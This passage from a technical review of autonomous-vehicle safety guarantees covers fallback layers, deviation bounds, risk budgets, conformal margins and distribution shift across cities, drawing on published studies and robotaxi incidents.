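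Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW test car. In one, they used a planner that picked random speeds and weaved from side to side without reacting to obstacles, and the layer still stopped the car in front of a foam dummy vehicle. In others, the car swerved around a simulated vehicle that cut in and around a foam pedestrian. The car remained safe in every experiment. Even if the experiments were independent, 127 trials without a failure only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 2.4%, so the case for very low risk has to rest on the proof.

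Pek and colleagues also tested the algorithm on recordings of critical situations in city traffic, and the car again executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. According to Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?*, the team replayed the recorded traffic to the algorithm. Recorded drivers can't react to the car, so the replay only tests whether the layer finds trajectories that satisfy its own criteria.

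*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* extends the method to traffic the car cannot see. It cites three Waymo collisions from 2023 and 2024 that caused only minor injuries, in which the other road user had been hidden behind a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV. The planner assumes that any area it can't see may contain a vehicle, and it keeps track of where hidden vehicles could be. The guarantee requires perfect perception of everything in view, and it covers hidden road users only if they obey the rules.

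The test was a simulated drive over a crest, where the car's view shortened from 50 metres to 15. At the target speed of 15 m/s, the car needs about 25 metres to stop, so it has to slow to roughly 11 m/s to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle just out of sight. A version of the planner that ignored hidden traffic could not stop in time when such a vehicle was there. A second version had a separate safety filter, which braked hard near the crest whether or not anything was there. The full planner anticipated the shorter view and slowed down early, so the filter never had to intervene.

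A deviation count has to use the complete system as the fallback policy, meaning an existing planner with the safety layer around it, rather than the fail-safe trajectory alone. If the new planner runs inside the same layer, the induction also covers it, because the argument doesn't depend on where the intended trajectory comes from. Counting deviations then matters for collisions the proof doesn't cover, such as those that follow a missed obstacle or another driver's illegal turn.

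### When no fallback is left

A fallback policy with a low measured risk can still fail to prevent a collision after taking over from another planner. When a team measures a cautious policy's risk, the policy drives from the start and avoids getting into dangerous situations. When it takes over, it inherits the other planner's speed and position. A policy that normally follows at 20 metres may have an excellent safety record and still be unable to stop in time if it takes over 8 metres behind the vehicle ahead.

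*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, defines the inevitable failure set as the situations from which no control input can prevent failure. A safety layer that detects the danger only after the car has entered this set is too late. The car can enter it without doing anything unusual, because another driver's sudden cut-in changes which situations are safe. A car at 15 m/s with the braking limits used above needs 25.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car hits them at about 7 m/s (17 miles an hour), even with the best possible fallback.

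The team can therefore count the episodes in which the car needed its fallback and no safe one was available, rather than counting deviations. Suppose a safety layer takes over in 200 of 10,000 episodes, and in two of them no manoeuvre could have avoided a collision. The fallback was unavailable in 1% of the episodes that needed it, but the figure that adds to collision risk is its share of all episodes, 0.02%.

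Pek and Althoff come closest to measuring this. They recorded four trips by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route in and near Munich, then ran their layer on the data afterwards. They reported the trip with the most interventions. Out of 6,157 attempts to verify what the driver was doing, the layer found a new fail-safe trajectory in 6,056 (98.36%) and failed in 101 (1.64%). They then examined all the failures by hand. Converted from their percentages, the causes were:

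| Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle in front | 26 |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| The layer did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 |
| The optimisation software failed to find a trajectory | 14 |
| A vehicle left the mapped area | 7 |

They judged the first three causes to be real dangers and the last three to be false alarms. The attempts are not independent, because one vehicle that turned into a parking area produced all seven in the last row.

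In most of the 1.64% of cases where the layer failed to find a new fail-safe trajectory, an automated car would still have had the previous one, and it would probably have worked. If the layer had been in control, it would also have kept the car from following so closely. But finding a trajectory on the computer shows only that it would be safe if everyone behaved lawfully.

The true rate is hard to observe because a log only contains the manoeuvre that the car made. The harm from a deviation is hard to observe for the same reason. Suppose a car drives on past a cyclist and nothing happens. Whether it could have stopped safely depends on how the driver of the van behind would have reacted to sudden braking, but that driver never had to react. If the car does brake and the van hits it, we can't tell from the log whether swerving would have worked. In both cases, we need a model of how other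 people would have responded.

A team can still use the log to count collisions that happen while the fallback is in control, some of which may have been avoidable, and failures to find a verified plan, many of which are harmless. The number of cases with no safe way out may lie anywhere between these two counts, or outside them if the layer's assumptions about other road users are wrong.

### What tests of fallback layers have measured

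*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), an early road test of a fallback layer, illustrates both the value of such a layer and the difficulty of showing that it is safe. It combined a neural network planner, trained on 300 hours of human driving, with a simple rule-based layer that checks whether each planned trajectory is physically feasible, legal and unlikely to cause a collision. If a trajectory fails a check, the layer generates alternatives that keep a steady speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop, and picks the acceptable one closest to the original plan.

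In simulation, the layer cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Close calls fell by 40% and harsh braking by 92%, but the car lagged well behind the original human driver 29.5% more often. Collisions also stayed low when the layer was used with networks trained on far less data.

The 95% figure comes from comparing two simulated systems. A "collision" meant coming within 5 centimetres of a road edge, an obstacle or another road user, so the rates aren't comparable with crash statistics. The other road users followed their recorded paths and could change only their speed to avoid hitting the car. That may have hidden some collisions, since a real driver might not have slowed down.

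Vitelli and colleagues also drove the system for more than 150 miles in San Francisco with safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control about 7.9% of the time, so a network driving without it would have deviated from the combined system in at least 7.9% of one-minute episodes. Counting deviations therefore could not give a useful bound on that network's collision risk. Even with no collisions, 150 miles would only support an upper limit of one collision per 50 miles.

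The layer's collision check used predictions of where other road users would go, so this fallback depended on a behaviour model. In one simulated failure, the network took the car close to the dividing line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had accepted the trajectory until then, and it intervened too late to keep a comfortable distance. The checks had no rule about how close the car could get to a lane boundary.

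The more recent *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes a series of fallbacks for a robot whose available actions all fail a safety check. The robot first stops. It then tries to back up to the last position where it had an acceptable action, then searches again among more options, and finally asks a human operator to take over. To keep stopping possible, the safety check rejects any action that would leave the robot too little room to brake.

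The paper, whose call to publish fallback frequencies came up earlier, gives them for its own tests. These used simulated robots that handle objects, with 600 episodes for each design:

| Design | Task completed | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Safety check | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Safety check and learned ranking of actions | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
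| Safety check and random choice of action | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |

The last design has far fewer collisions than the first, but it fails most of its tasks and often gets stuck. The test plan calls for a separate frequency for each step of the ladder, but the results combine them into one figure. For a car, the separate figures matter a great deal because a brief stop at a junction and a request for human help carry different risks.

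### Is stopping safe?

Most of these designs end in a standstill. Two events in San Francisco show what can go wrong after the car reaches one.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and came to a stop. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. The following month, Cruise filed a recall of 950 cars with NHTSA and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar crash.

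The software's second fallback, pulling over, caused the dragging, rather than the first stop. The software chose to pull over because it had assessed the crash incorrectly. After a minor bump, moving out of traffic is often the better choice. Under RSS, a stationary car must not set off while something is too close in front of it, but that rule could have prevented the dragging only if the software had detected the person under the car. Ranking fallbacks thus adds a risk, because the software has to identify which one fits, often just after an event that has disrupted or damaged its sensors.

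On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped in the street and held up traffic. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation. The company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some answers came late. Waymo suspended its service during the outage.

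In this case stopping was itself the problem, mainly because the stopped cars were in the way. A collision count would record these stops as successes, even if one had blocked an ambulance. The requests also show that the last step of a ladder can become unavailable to many cars at once. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request. They can answer 1,200 requests an hour, which may be enough on every normal day. If 2,000 requests arrive within an hour, 800 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last car in the queue must wait another 40 minutes. A log from ordinary days would have shown almost no delay, however many trips it contained.

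Pek and Althoff's definition of a safe ending depends on where the car stops. Their example is a standstill in dedicated areas, so stopping in a traffic lane at a dark junction would probably not qualify. To meet the definition, a car would have to check before entering the junction that it could also get out without help.

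## What do other guarantees assume about road users that this one does not?

The deviation bound assumes little about other road users beyond the no-foreknowledge condition. Other published guarantees assume more, but several also specify which action the planner should take, which a count of deviations can't do.

### Spending a risk budget

A planner can treat collision risk as a budget that it spends as it drives. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, begin with a limit that they call an interval risk bound:

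P(collision within T steps) ≤ ρ₀ + δT

Here ρ₀ is a fixed allowance and δ is the amount added to it at each step. For a single task, such as one turn, a designer can set δ to zero and let the planner use all of ρ₀ on the turn.

A planner that keeps replanning can exceed its risk limit even if each of its plans respects that limit. Suppose a racing car may crash with probability at most 10% over two sharp bends. Taking either bend fast carries a 10% risk, and taking it slowly carries none. The planner decides to take the first bend fast and the second slowly, for a total risk of 10%. If the car gets through the first bend, the planner replans with a new 10% limit and takes the second bend fast as well. The total risk is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%.

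Huang and colleagues prevent this by carrying the remaining budget forward:

1. The budget starts at ρ₀.
2. At each step, the planner looks for the best plan whose predicted risk fits the budget. This includes the risk of an emergency stop from each point of the plan.
3. The vehicle carries out the first step of the plan. The planner subtracts the probability of a collision in that step, plus the probability of a collision during an emergency stop straight after it.
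4. If no plan fits the budget, the vehicle brakes as hard as it can and waits until a plan fits again.
5. The budget grows by δ after every step.

The planner has already subtracted the risk of an emergency stop from its risk budget, so it can always make one without exceeding that budget. The proof is by induction over steps and assumes that a plan fits the budget at the start. It also defines a stationary vehicle as safe, even if another vehicle hits it.

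In the first simulation, a bus-sized vehicle met another vehicle turning left at a junction in a trailer yard. The permitted risk was 1%. Over 1,000 trials, the budget planner collided in 1.0%, while a planner that made optimistic assumptions about what it would observe later collided in 1.5%. The difference, about 10 collisions versus 15, could easily be chance. A more cautious planner collided in 0.1% of trials, and its driving cost was less than 1% higher.

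The second simulation had three trucks and a collision risk limit of one in a million. The budget planner's cost was 9.6% lower than the cautious planner's, and neither collided in 1,000 trials. But that result only shows with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the limit.

Huang and colleagues also ran the planner on a real truck that turned into an aisle as another truck approached. The other vehicles were simulated for safety. The real truck stayed within its budget, which started at 10⁻⁵ and grew by 10⁻⁶ per step. If the budget grows every planning cycle, 20 times a second, the bound on collision risk passes 7% after an hour.

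The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the probabilities that the planner subtracts from its risk budget. Huang and colleagues assume that someone has already learned and validated the prediction model, and in their experiments the other vehicles' movements did not depend on the truck's. In the first simulation, they drew the other vehicle's path from the same model that the planner used to predict it, so the test checked the planner's risk tracking under a correct forecast. If a model understates every risk by a factor of ten, the planner can use up its budget as calculated while taking ten times the risk the budget allows.

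### Margins from past prediction errors

Conformal prediction, which sets the radius of the tubes described earlier, works with any predictor, good or bad. Prashar (2024), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, a master's thesis, describes the general procedure. With nine recorded pedestrians, it works like this:

1. The predictor forecasts each pedestrian's path, and the team notes the largest distance between the forecast and the real path. In order, the nine errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0 metres.
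2. The team wants a margin that is wide enough for the next pedestrian at least 80% of the time. It multiplies 0.8 by 9 + 1 to get 8, and would round up if the result were not a whole number.
3. The eighth smallest error is 1.2 metres, so the margin is 1.2 metres.

If the tenth pedestrian comes from the same source as the other nine, the tenth error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is at most 1.2 metres. The argument uses only the order of the errors, so it holds for any distribution of errors. A poor predictor makes the margin wider, but the guarantee remains valid.

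The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the ten cases would not change their joint probabilities. Independent encounters in the same kind of traffic satisfy it.

Guaranteeing a low failure rate still takes a lot of data. For a rate of δ, the team needs at least 1/δ − 1 recordings, and with fewer the procedure returns an infinite margin. At 10⁻⁸ per ten seconds, that is 100 million recordings, or 278,000 hours. To be 95% sure that the margin from its particular set of recordings is wide enough, the team needs three times as many, just as it does to bound a deviation rate from a clean log. This is far less data than the trillions of kilometres that Cheng and colleagues projected for learned tubes, because the team calibrates a single margin instead of a tube for every situation. But that margin would be the largest error in 100 million recordings, which could leave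 the car very little room to drive.

The chosen rate is also an average over scenes. A margin that holds in 90% of scenes might still fail in every scene outside a school, if those scenes make up a tenth of the total.

*Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) applies these ideas to motorway driving. It reduces more than 140,000 three-second stretches of driving on the US-101 highway to 17 typical movements. A neural network selects which of the 17 a nearby car might make next, and a calibration step adds movements to that set until it rarely omits the one the car actually makes.

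Chen and colleagues calibrated the network on 23,919 trajectories with conformal prediction and tested it on others. With a target miss rate of 10%, the network missed the real movement 10.2% of the time. With a target of 1%, it missed 1.07%, and with a target of 0.04%, it missed 0.06%. For their main results, they used another calibration method, which put the miss rate below 0.039% with 99% confidence. They say this is still too high for real driving, although a missed movement doesn't necessarily lead to a crash.

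They then simulated 1,000 twenty-second drives among three to seven other cars. There were 7 frontal or side collisions and 20 rear-end collisions, so 2.7% of the drives ended in a crash if none had more than one. The simulated drivers chose their movements from those the network considered possible, so the crashes can't be explained by movements the network missed. In almost all of the crashes, other cars had surrounded the planner's car and left it no safe plan, so even a valid margin could not help. Chen and colleagues point out that real drivers don't pick at random among all possible movements, so they would trap a car less often.

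### When people react to a new policy

A margin calculated from old recordings reflects how people behaved around the old policy. If the new policy approaches crossings faster, some pedestrians who used to cross will wait, and others will hurry. The errors under the old and new policies are then no longer exchangeable. Recording new encounters doesn't solve this problem, because a new margin changes the car's plan, and people may react differently again.

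Prashar bounds how far the distribution of errors can shift and widens the margin accordingly. He measures the shift by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Even a modest shift can undo a guarantee about rare events. If the divergence can be as large as 0.1, a margin that held 90% of the time may hold only 74% of the time, and a failure rate of one in a million may rise to 1.2%. The size of the shift is unknown in advance, so Prashar's planner has to estimate it while driving.

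Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, whose pedestrian simulation illustrated the problem earlier, limit people's reactions more directly. They assume that a small change in the car's commands causes at most a proportionate change in anyone's path. The car then improves its plan in rounds:

1. The team chooses a starting margin r that it knows to be safe, such as two metres, and the planner computes a plan that respects it.
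2. The car carries out this plan many times, and the team uses the recorded errors to calculate q, the margin that the current plan actually needs.
3. The team calculates how far the next plan could move people from their present paths. This is at most β times the largest change in any of the car's commands.
4. The new margin is the sum of the two:

r_new = q + β × ‖new plan − old plan‖

5. The planner computes a plan for the new margin, and the next round begins.

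Steps 3 to 5 are circular, because the new margin depends on a plan that the planner can compute only once it has the margin. One solution is a numerical search for the smallest margin that satisfies the equation. The other assumes that the planner's commands change by at most L for each metre of margin. With κ = βL below 1 and q no larger than r, a sufficient margin is

r_new = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

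In a test with drones, the margin r started at 8 metres. With q at 1.31 metres and κ at 0.6, the next margin was 3.82 metres. If q is larger than r, a similar formula widens the margin.

The theorem's guarantee applies in every round, including those before the margin settles. With the settings used in the tests, the team can be 95% confident that each new plan keeps its safety distance at least 90% of the time, provided the planner can find a plan for the new margin. That confidence level applies to a single update, which leaves a 5% chance of error each time, and over 20 updates those chances add up to 100%.

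The weakest assumption concerns β, which the proof calculates as

β = (L_yx A + L_yu) × (1 + L_yy + L_yy² + … + L_yy^(T−1))

L_yx and L_yu limit how strongly a person's next position responds to the car's position and to its current command, and A limits how far a changed command can move the car. L_yy limits how much of a difference in the person's position carries over to the next step. If differences carry over unchanged, the sum in brackets equals T. If they can grow by 5% a step, the sum is 209 after 50 steps and about 10¹⁴ after 600, which would make the margin far too wide to be useful. A team can estimate β from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

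People also make yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a pedestrian steps out if an approaching car is going slower than 20 miles an hour and otherwise waits. Slowing from 20.5 to 19.5 then changes the pedestrian's position by several metres within a few seconds, so no small value of β is correct.

In the pedestrian simulation, the margin shrank from its cautious start to about 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed within it at the target rate throughout. The fixed margin that failed earlier was only about 0.54, which allowed plans that scored better on the planner's objective. A method that recalibrated after each round without adding the β term also failed almost completely in the early rounds, but recovered once the plan stopped changing. The β term therefore mattered most while the plan was changing quickly.

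The drone test, in which one drone flew among five others, is weaker evidence because every method avoided collisions in every run, including those without the correction. This is probably because the other drones had trained together to avoid one another. The drone's margin fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, while its progress score rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. The paper proves that the margin converges only for κ below one third, so the theorem does not cover the convergence observed at κ = 0.6.

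Both tests permitted a 10% failure rate. The theorem's statistical allowance for n runs is √(ln(1/0.05)/2n), which must be smaller than the permitted failure rate. For a rate of one in a million, the car would need about 1.5 trillion runs per update. A sharper inequality would reduce this to roughly three million, the same as for a deviation count. But the car would have to repeat the runs after every update, because they must show how people react to the current plan, whereas a shadow-mode log can serve for many updates.

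### Small changes on every trip, large changes on a few

The deviation bound and the sensitivity method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suit opposite kinds of update. Suppose an update makes the car approach every crossing 0.2 metres per second faster. The deviation bound is then vacuous, because the car deviates on every trip. But if pedestrians move by at most half a metre for each metre per second of change in the car's speed, the sensitivity method adds only 10 centimetres to the margin.

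Now suppose an update makes the car drive 10 metres per second faster on one trip in 10,000. This adds at most 0.0001 to the deviation bound, however people react. Under the sensitivity method, the same change adds five metres to the margin in that situation, and the planner may find no plan that keeps that margin. The method's assumption about pedestrians is also least credible here, since few people respond in proportion to a car that suddenly appears at twice the usual speed.

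A team that knows how strongly people react doesn't have to count every deviation as a collision. If it has misjudged how strongly they react, its guarantee may be false.

### Adjusting caution from observed losses

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust the car's caution directly, without first calibrating a margin around each prediction. A single number λ controls how boldly the planner drives. After each step, the software observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, such as a score for coming too close to someone, and updates λ:

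λ_new = λ + η(ε − ℓ)

Here ε is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The car drives more cautiously when the loss exceeds ε and less cautiously when the loss is below ε.

The theorem limits the average loss over the first t steps:

average loss ≤ ε + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K]/t

where λ₁ is the starting value. The proof adds up all the updates. Whenever losses run above target, λ falls by η times the excess, so the total excess equals the total fall in λ divided by η. It then remains to show that λ can't keep falling. That follows from a condition called "eventually safe": if λ stays at or below some value λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever happens. The excess is therefore limited, and its effect on the average shrinks as t grows.

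The result does not require accurate predictions or independence between steps, and it holds even if other people are hostile. But in traffic, "eventually safe" is itself an assumption about other people, because a stationary car is safe only if nobody drives into it. Even where a cautious setting works, K can be large. If the car may need 30 steps to get clear of danger, incurring a loss of 1 at each, and ε is 0.001, then K must be at least 30,000 steps for the average loss to be low enough, which is 50 minutes at ten steps a second.

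A low average loss is also very different from a low risk on this trip. Multiplying the theorem by t gives a limit on the total loss:

total loss ≤ εt + (λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K

If a collision counts as a loss of 1 and λ starts at or above λ_safe, the right-hand side is always at least 1, because K is at least 1. The theorem therefore can't rule out a crash on the first trip, and it gives no probability for one.

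The main experiment illustrates this gap. A simulated robot crossed a space full of pedestrians whose paths came from a real recording. The robot's target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person.

| Planner | Time to goal | Average distance | Smallest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for coming close | 8.6 s | 4.1 m | 0.16 m | Yes |
| Adjusted caution, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 3.3 m | 0.61 m | Yes |
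| Adjusted caution, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 3.6 m | 1.27 m | No |
| Adjusted prediction regions, fastest setting | 24.7 s | 4.8 m | 0.79 m | Yes |
| Maximum caution | Never arrived | 6.3 m | 2.27 m | No |

All five planners met the target for average distance, but three collided. When set to adjust quickly, the method of Lekeufack and colleagues was safe and much quicker than the planner that avoided prediction regions, because it ignored bad predictions about people who were not in the way. The results come from a single scene, and the pedestrians were recorded, so they could not step aside.

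Another of their simulations fits the theorem better. A robot picks items from a conveyor belt, and the software adjusts the belt's speed so that about 5% of grasps fail. A failed grasp does little harm and the next one soon follows, so the long-run failure rate is what matters.

### How badly would someone else have to drive?

A log without collisions doesn't show how close the car came to one. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues (2023), in *A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles’ Riskiness*, measure this by replaying recorded episodes in a simulator and making the other drivers behave worse. The counterfactual safety margin is the smallest amount of misbehaviour that would cause a collision with more than a negligible probability. A car that would be hit if a crossing driver looked away for half a second has a smaller margin than one that would be hit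 only if the driver looked away for two seconds.

They model five kinds of misbehaviour, each with its own scale:

- aggressive driving, set by a parameter of the simulated driver
- distraction, measured by how long drivers receive no new information
- ignoring a stop sign or red light, measured by its probability
- slow reflexes, measured by the delay before drivers see what has happened
- failing to notice the car until it is close, measured by that distance

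An insurer or regulator can use the method without access to the planner. Replaying the car's recorded path as if the car did not react gives a lower limit on the margin, assuming the car's real reaction would not have made things worse. Calculating the best possible evasive manoeuvre gives an upper limit.

In simulated tests, more misbehaviour led to more collisions on average, although in a few cases a very strong disturbance prevented one. Zanardi and colleagues then handicapped a simulated driver, once by adding a 0.2-second delay and once by limiting its view to 10 metres. Both versions generally had smaller margins than the original, as expected. Margins did not clearly differ between 100 faster and 100 slower episodes, but the injuries from the simulated crashes were more severe at higher speed.

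The method can rank cars and places, but it gives no upper bound on collision risk. A bound would require knowing how often people misbehave to each degree, and Zanardi and colleagues say they have yet to work out the statistical confidence of their results. The ranking also depends on the simulated drivers, but it could still help a team that counts deviations decide which to review first.

### What behaviour models are good for

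A collision rate for the whole fleet does not help a planner choose an action now. The deviation bound is the same on an empty road as it is beside a playground. A planner with a behaviour model can distinguish the two, and it can proceed when the worst case is possible but very unlikely. In the experiment above, the robot with maximum caution never reached its goal.

*Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control* (Börve, Murgovski and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that is more cautious when it has less data. At a crossing, another driver may brake or drive through, with probabilities that depend on what both vehicles are doing. A model learns these probabilities from n recorded decisions, and the planner guards against every set of probabilities within a certain distance of the estimate. In the paper's example, this distance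 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. With few recordings, the car plans for nearly the worst case. As the number of recordings grows, its performance approaches that of a planner that knows the true probabilities.

This method allows for the other driver reacting to the self-driving car, which earlier conformal guarantees ignored, according to Börve and colleagues. But it assumes a complete list of the other driver's options and a known way of carrying out each one. For example, the list would have to include braking, then changing one's mind and accelerating.

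Models can also warn of danger in a particular scene. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) scores a driven path from 0 to 1 by how near it came to an unsafe interaction and how long it stayed there. The score starts as a physical estimate based on reaction time, closing speed and available braking, which a learned model then adjusts to the situation. The score can distinguish a comfortable pass from one that avoided contact by a fraction of a second, though neither would add to a collision count.

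*RISE* (2026) tests whether a driving model that predicts how a scene will develop can warn of hazards in advance. The test measures how often a hazardous scene gets a higher risk score than a safe one. With training on altered scenes that show what could have gone wrong, the rate was 93% to 96% for hazards one to four seconds ahead. Without that training it was about 50%, no better than guessing. The test scenes were altered in the same way, so the results don't show how well the warnings would work in ordinary traffic. The model classified 96% of the test scenes correctly, but if only one real scene in 10,000 is dangerous and the errors are spread evenly, it would give about 400 false alarms for every correct warning.

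The bound holds for any planner, so a team can use behaviour models for driving and still compute the bound by counting deviations. If a model misjudges a cyclist and the planner does something the fallback would not, the log records a deviation, so the error may raise the bound but can't make it false.

The table compares the guarantees, including those from earlier sections. In the data column, δ is the permitted failure rate.

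| Method | Assumption about other road users | Data needed | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk budget | They move with the probabilities that the model predicts | A validated prediction model | Collision risk of at most ρ₀ + δT, not counting collisions while stationary |
| Conformal margin | They behave as in the recordings, even if the car's policy changes | At least 1/δ − 1 recorded encounters | People stay within the margin at the chosen rate, averaged over scenes |
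| Iterative policy updates | Their paths change at most in proportion to the car's commands, by a known factor | A safe starting margin and new runs after every update | The chosen safety rate in each round, at a stated confidence level |
| Planning against a range of probabilities | They choose from a known list of decisions and carry them out in known ways | Recorded decisions; more data permits less caution | Collision risk within a limit over the planning horizon |
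| Conformal Decision Theory | A cautious enough setting keeps the average loss low, whatever they do | Losses observed while driving | A low average loss in the long run |
| Counterfactual safety margin | Their real misbehaviour resembles the simulated kinds | Logs of normal driving and a simulator | A ranking of cars and places, with no bound on risk |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and fail-safe planning | They stay within assumed physical limits and traffic rules | Values for those limits, but no mileage | The car does not cause a collision |
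| Limit on action probabilities (SPoRt) | Their responses to an action do not depend on which policy chose it | Recorded runs of the base policy | Collision risk of at most α^T times the base policy's |
| Deviation bound | They respond only to what the car has done so far | About 3/δ shadow-mode episodes, if none is marked | Collision risk of at most the fallback's plus the deviation rate, in similar driving |

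## When does the guarantee fail on real roads?

The deviation bound applies only to driving like that in the log, but robotaxi companies keep changing where they drive and which cars they use. In July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon operate without a human behind the wheel in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and that it had begun testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5. It also plans to expand to London, Munich and Singapore. A log from Phoenix contains no snowstorms like Denver's and no left-hand traffic like London's.

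### Traffic that differs from the log

Let q be the share of marked episodes in the logged traffic, meaning those in which the planner deviates or the fallback collides. A team can widen its bound for new traffic if it is willing to state two limits. No kind of episode in the log becomes more than w times as common, and at most a share s of the new episodes are of a kind that the log doesn't cover. Then

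q_new ≤ w × q + s

The first term uses the same reasoning as SPoRt's factor α, except that w applies to the traffic, once per episode. The second term counts every unfamiliar episode as a collision.

A change in driving hours illustrates this. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) presents two studies of how crash risk varies with time and place. Awan (2026) reports in *Waymo research* that human drivers cover only about 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., but they crash two to six times as often as average in those hours. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 6% of its miles overnight, about four times the human share.

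If a team's log followed the human mix of hours and its cars then drove Waymo's hours, w would be 4 and the bound would quadruple. Because the team knows exactly what changed, it can get a tighter bound by counting day and night separately. If night episodes are four times as likely to get a mark as the average episode, the new hours raise the overall rate by only 14%. But counting separately requires enough night episodes in the log. Of 10,000 logged episodes, only about 150 would be at night, and even if none of them got a mark, the upper limit on the night rate would be 2%.

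Differences between places can be larger than differences between hours. On surface streets, human drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. For a bound on fatal crashes in Boston to hold in Memphis, w would have to be at least 8.4. It would probably have to be much higher, because w must cover the increase in every kind of episode, and 8.4 is an average.

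No value of w covers conditions that are missing from the log. Waymo notes that the cities behind its safety figures have no notable snow. If snow lay on the road for 3% of trips in Denver, s would be 0.03 and the bound would be at least 3%, however long the Phoenix log was. The team could keep its cars parked when it snows, which narrows the operational design domain, or it could let the fallback drive in the snow with safety drivers on board and log those trips. Road works raise the same problem for a single street, which a team can treat as new territory until it has logged enough trips on the new layout.

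Both w and s are themselves assumptions. To show that s is below one in a million, a team would need about 3 million episodes from the new traffic, all of familiar kinds. With that many episodes, it could count the marked ones directly and wouldn't need s. The team can also notice changes only in what it records, so if it logs the hour and the weather, it may miss a change in a nearby school's timetable.

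Insurers face the same problem when they price a robotaxi service in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimates each city's crash rate partly from its own record and partly from other cities. In a simplified version of the model, the weight on a city's own record is

Z = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

where N is the number of crashes in that city and τ measures how much cities differ. Jang applied the full model to 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, over 116 million miles. The weights came out between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the other cities. For a new city, N is zero and everything depends on the others.

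Jang first used a standard assumption about τ, but the resulting intervals for hypothetical new cities spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang replaced it with a tighter one. The tighter assumption may be reasonable for setting a price, but the width of the new intervals depends heavily on it, because four cities provide little information about how unusual a fifth might be. Jang also tried a learned measure of how similar cities are, and calculated that it would take about twelve cities to detect its advantage.

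### People who recognise a driverless car

Many people can now recognise a robotaxi by its sensors and markings, but that alone does not violate the no-foreknowledge condition. If the same car, with the same markings and an empty driver's seat, collected the log, the log already includes how people behave around robotaxis.

The condition fails if the log comes from cars with a safety driver and the released cars have none. A pedestrian who looks for a driver and sees an empty seat may behave differently even before the planner and the fallback choose different actions.

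The planner's reputation can also break the guarantee, though more slowly. Suppose the new planner gives way to any driver who edges forward at a junction, where the fallback would have kept going. The log correctly marks these episodes, which are rare because few drivers edge forward. Six months after release, local drivers have learned that edging forward works and do it to every robotaxi they meet. The true share of marked episodes could now be ten times the share in the log. Within each episode, people still react only to what they see, but their reactions also depend on memories of earlier episodes, which the planner has changed.

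TRL, a British transport research organisation, observed a related effect in a driving simulator. Participants crossed a give-way junction where either 20% or 80% of the passing vehicles were automated, and they pulled into smaller gaps when more were automated. They may have trusted automated vehicles to brake for them, or they may have responded to how those vehicles moved, which the no-foreknowledge condition allows. The effect could be quite different on a real road, where people can get hurt.

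Crash records are consistent with people driving differently around robotaxis, but can't establish that they do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often per mile. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars only 40% less often, and the 95% interval, from 65% less to 3% more, includes no difference. People may follow robotaxis too closely or misjudge when they will brake. But a careful driver has far more control over the gap in front than the gap behind, so this difference could arise even if nobody treated robotaxis differently.

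A staged release avoids much of this problem. The team installs the new planner in some cars and keeps the old release in others that look identical. Both groups drive the same streets in the same months, and the cars on the old release run the new planner in shadow mode. People's current beliefs about robotaxis then affect both groups, and nobody on the street can tell which car runs which software. The bound reflects current traffic, although the fleet's reputation may keep changing as the new planner takes over more cars.

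### Deliberate interference

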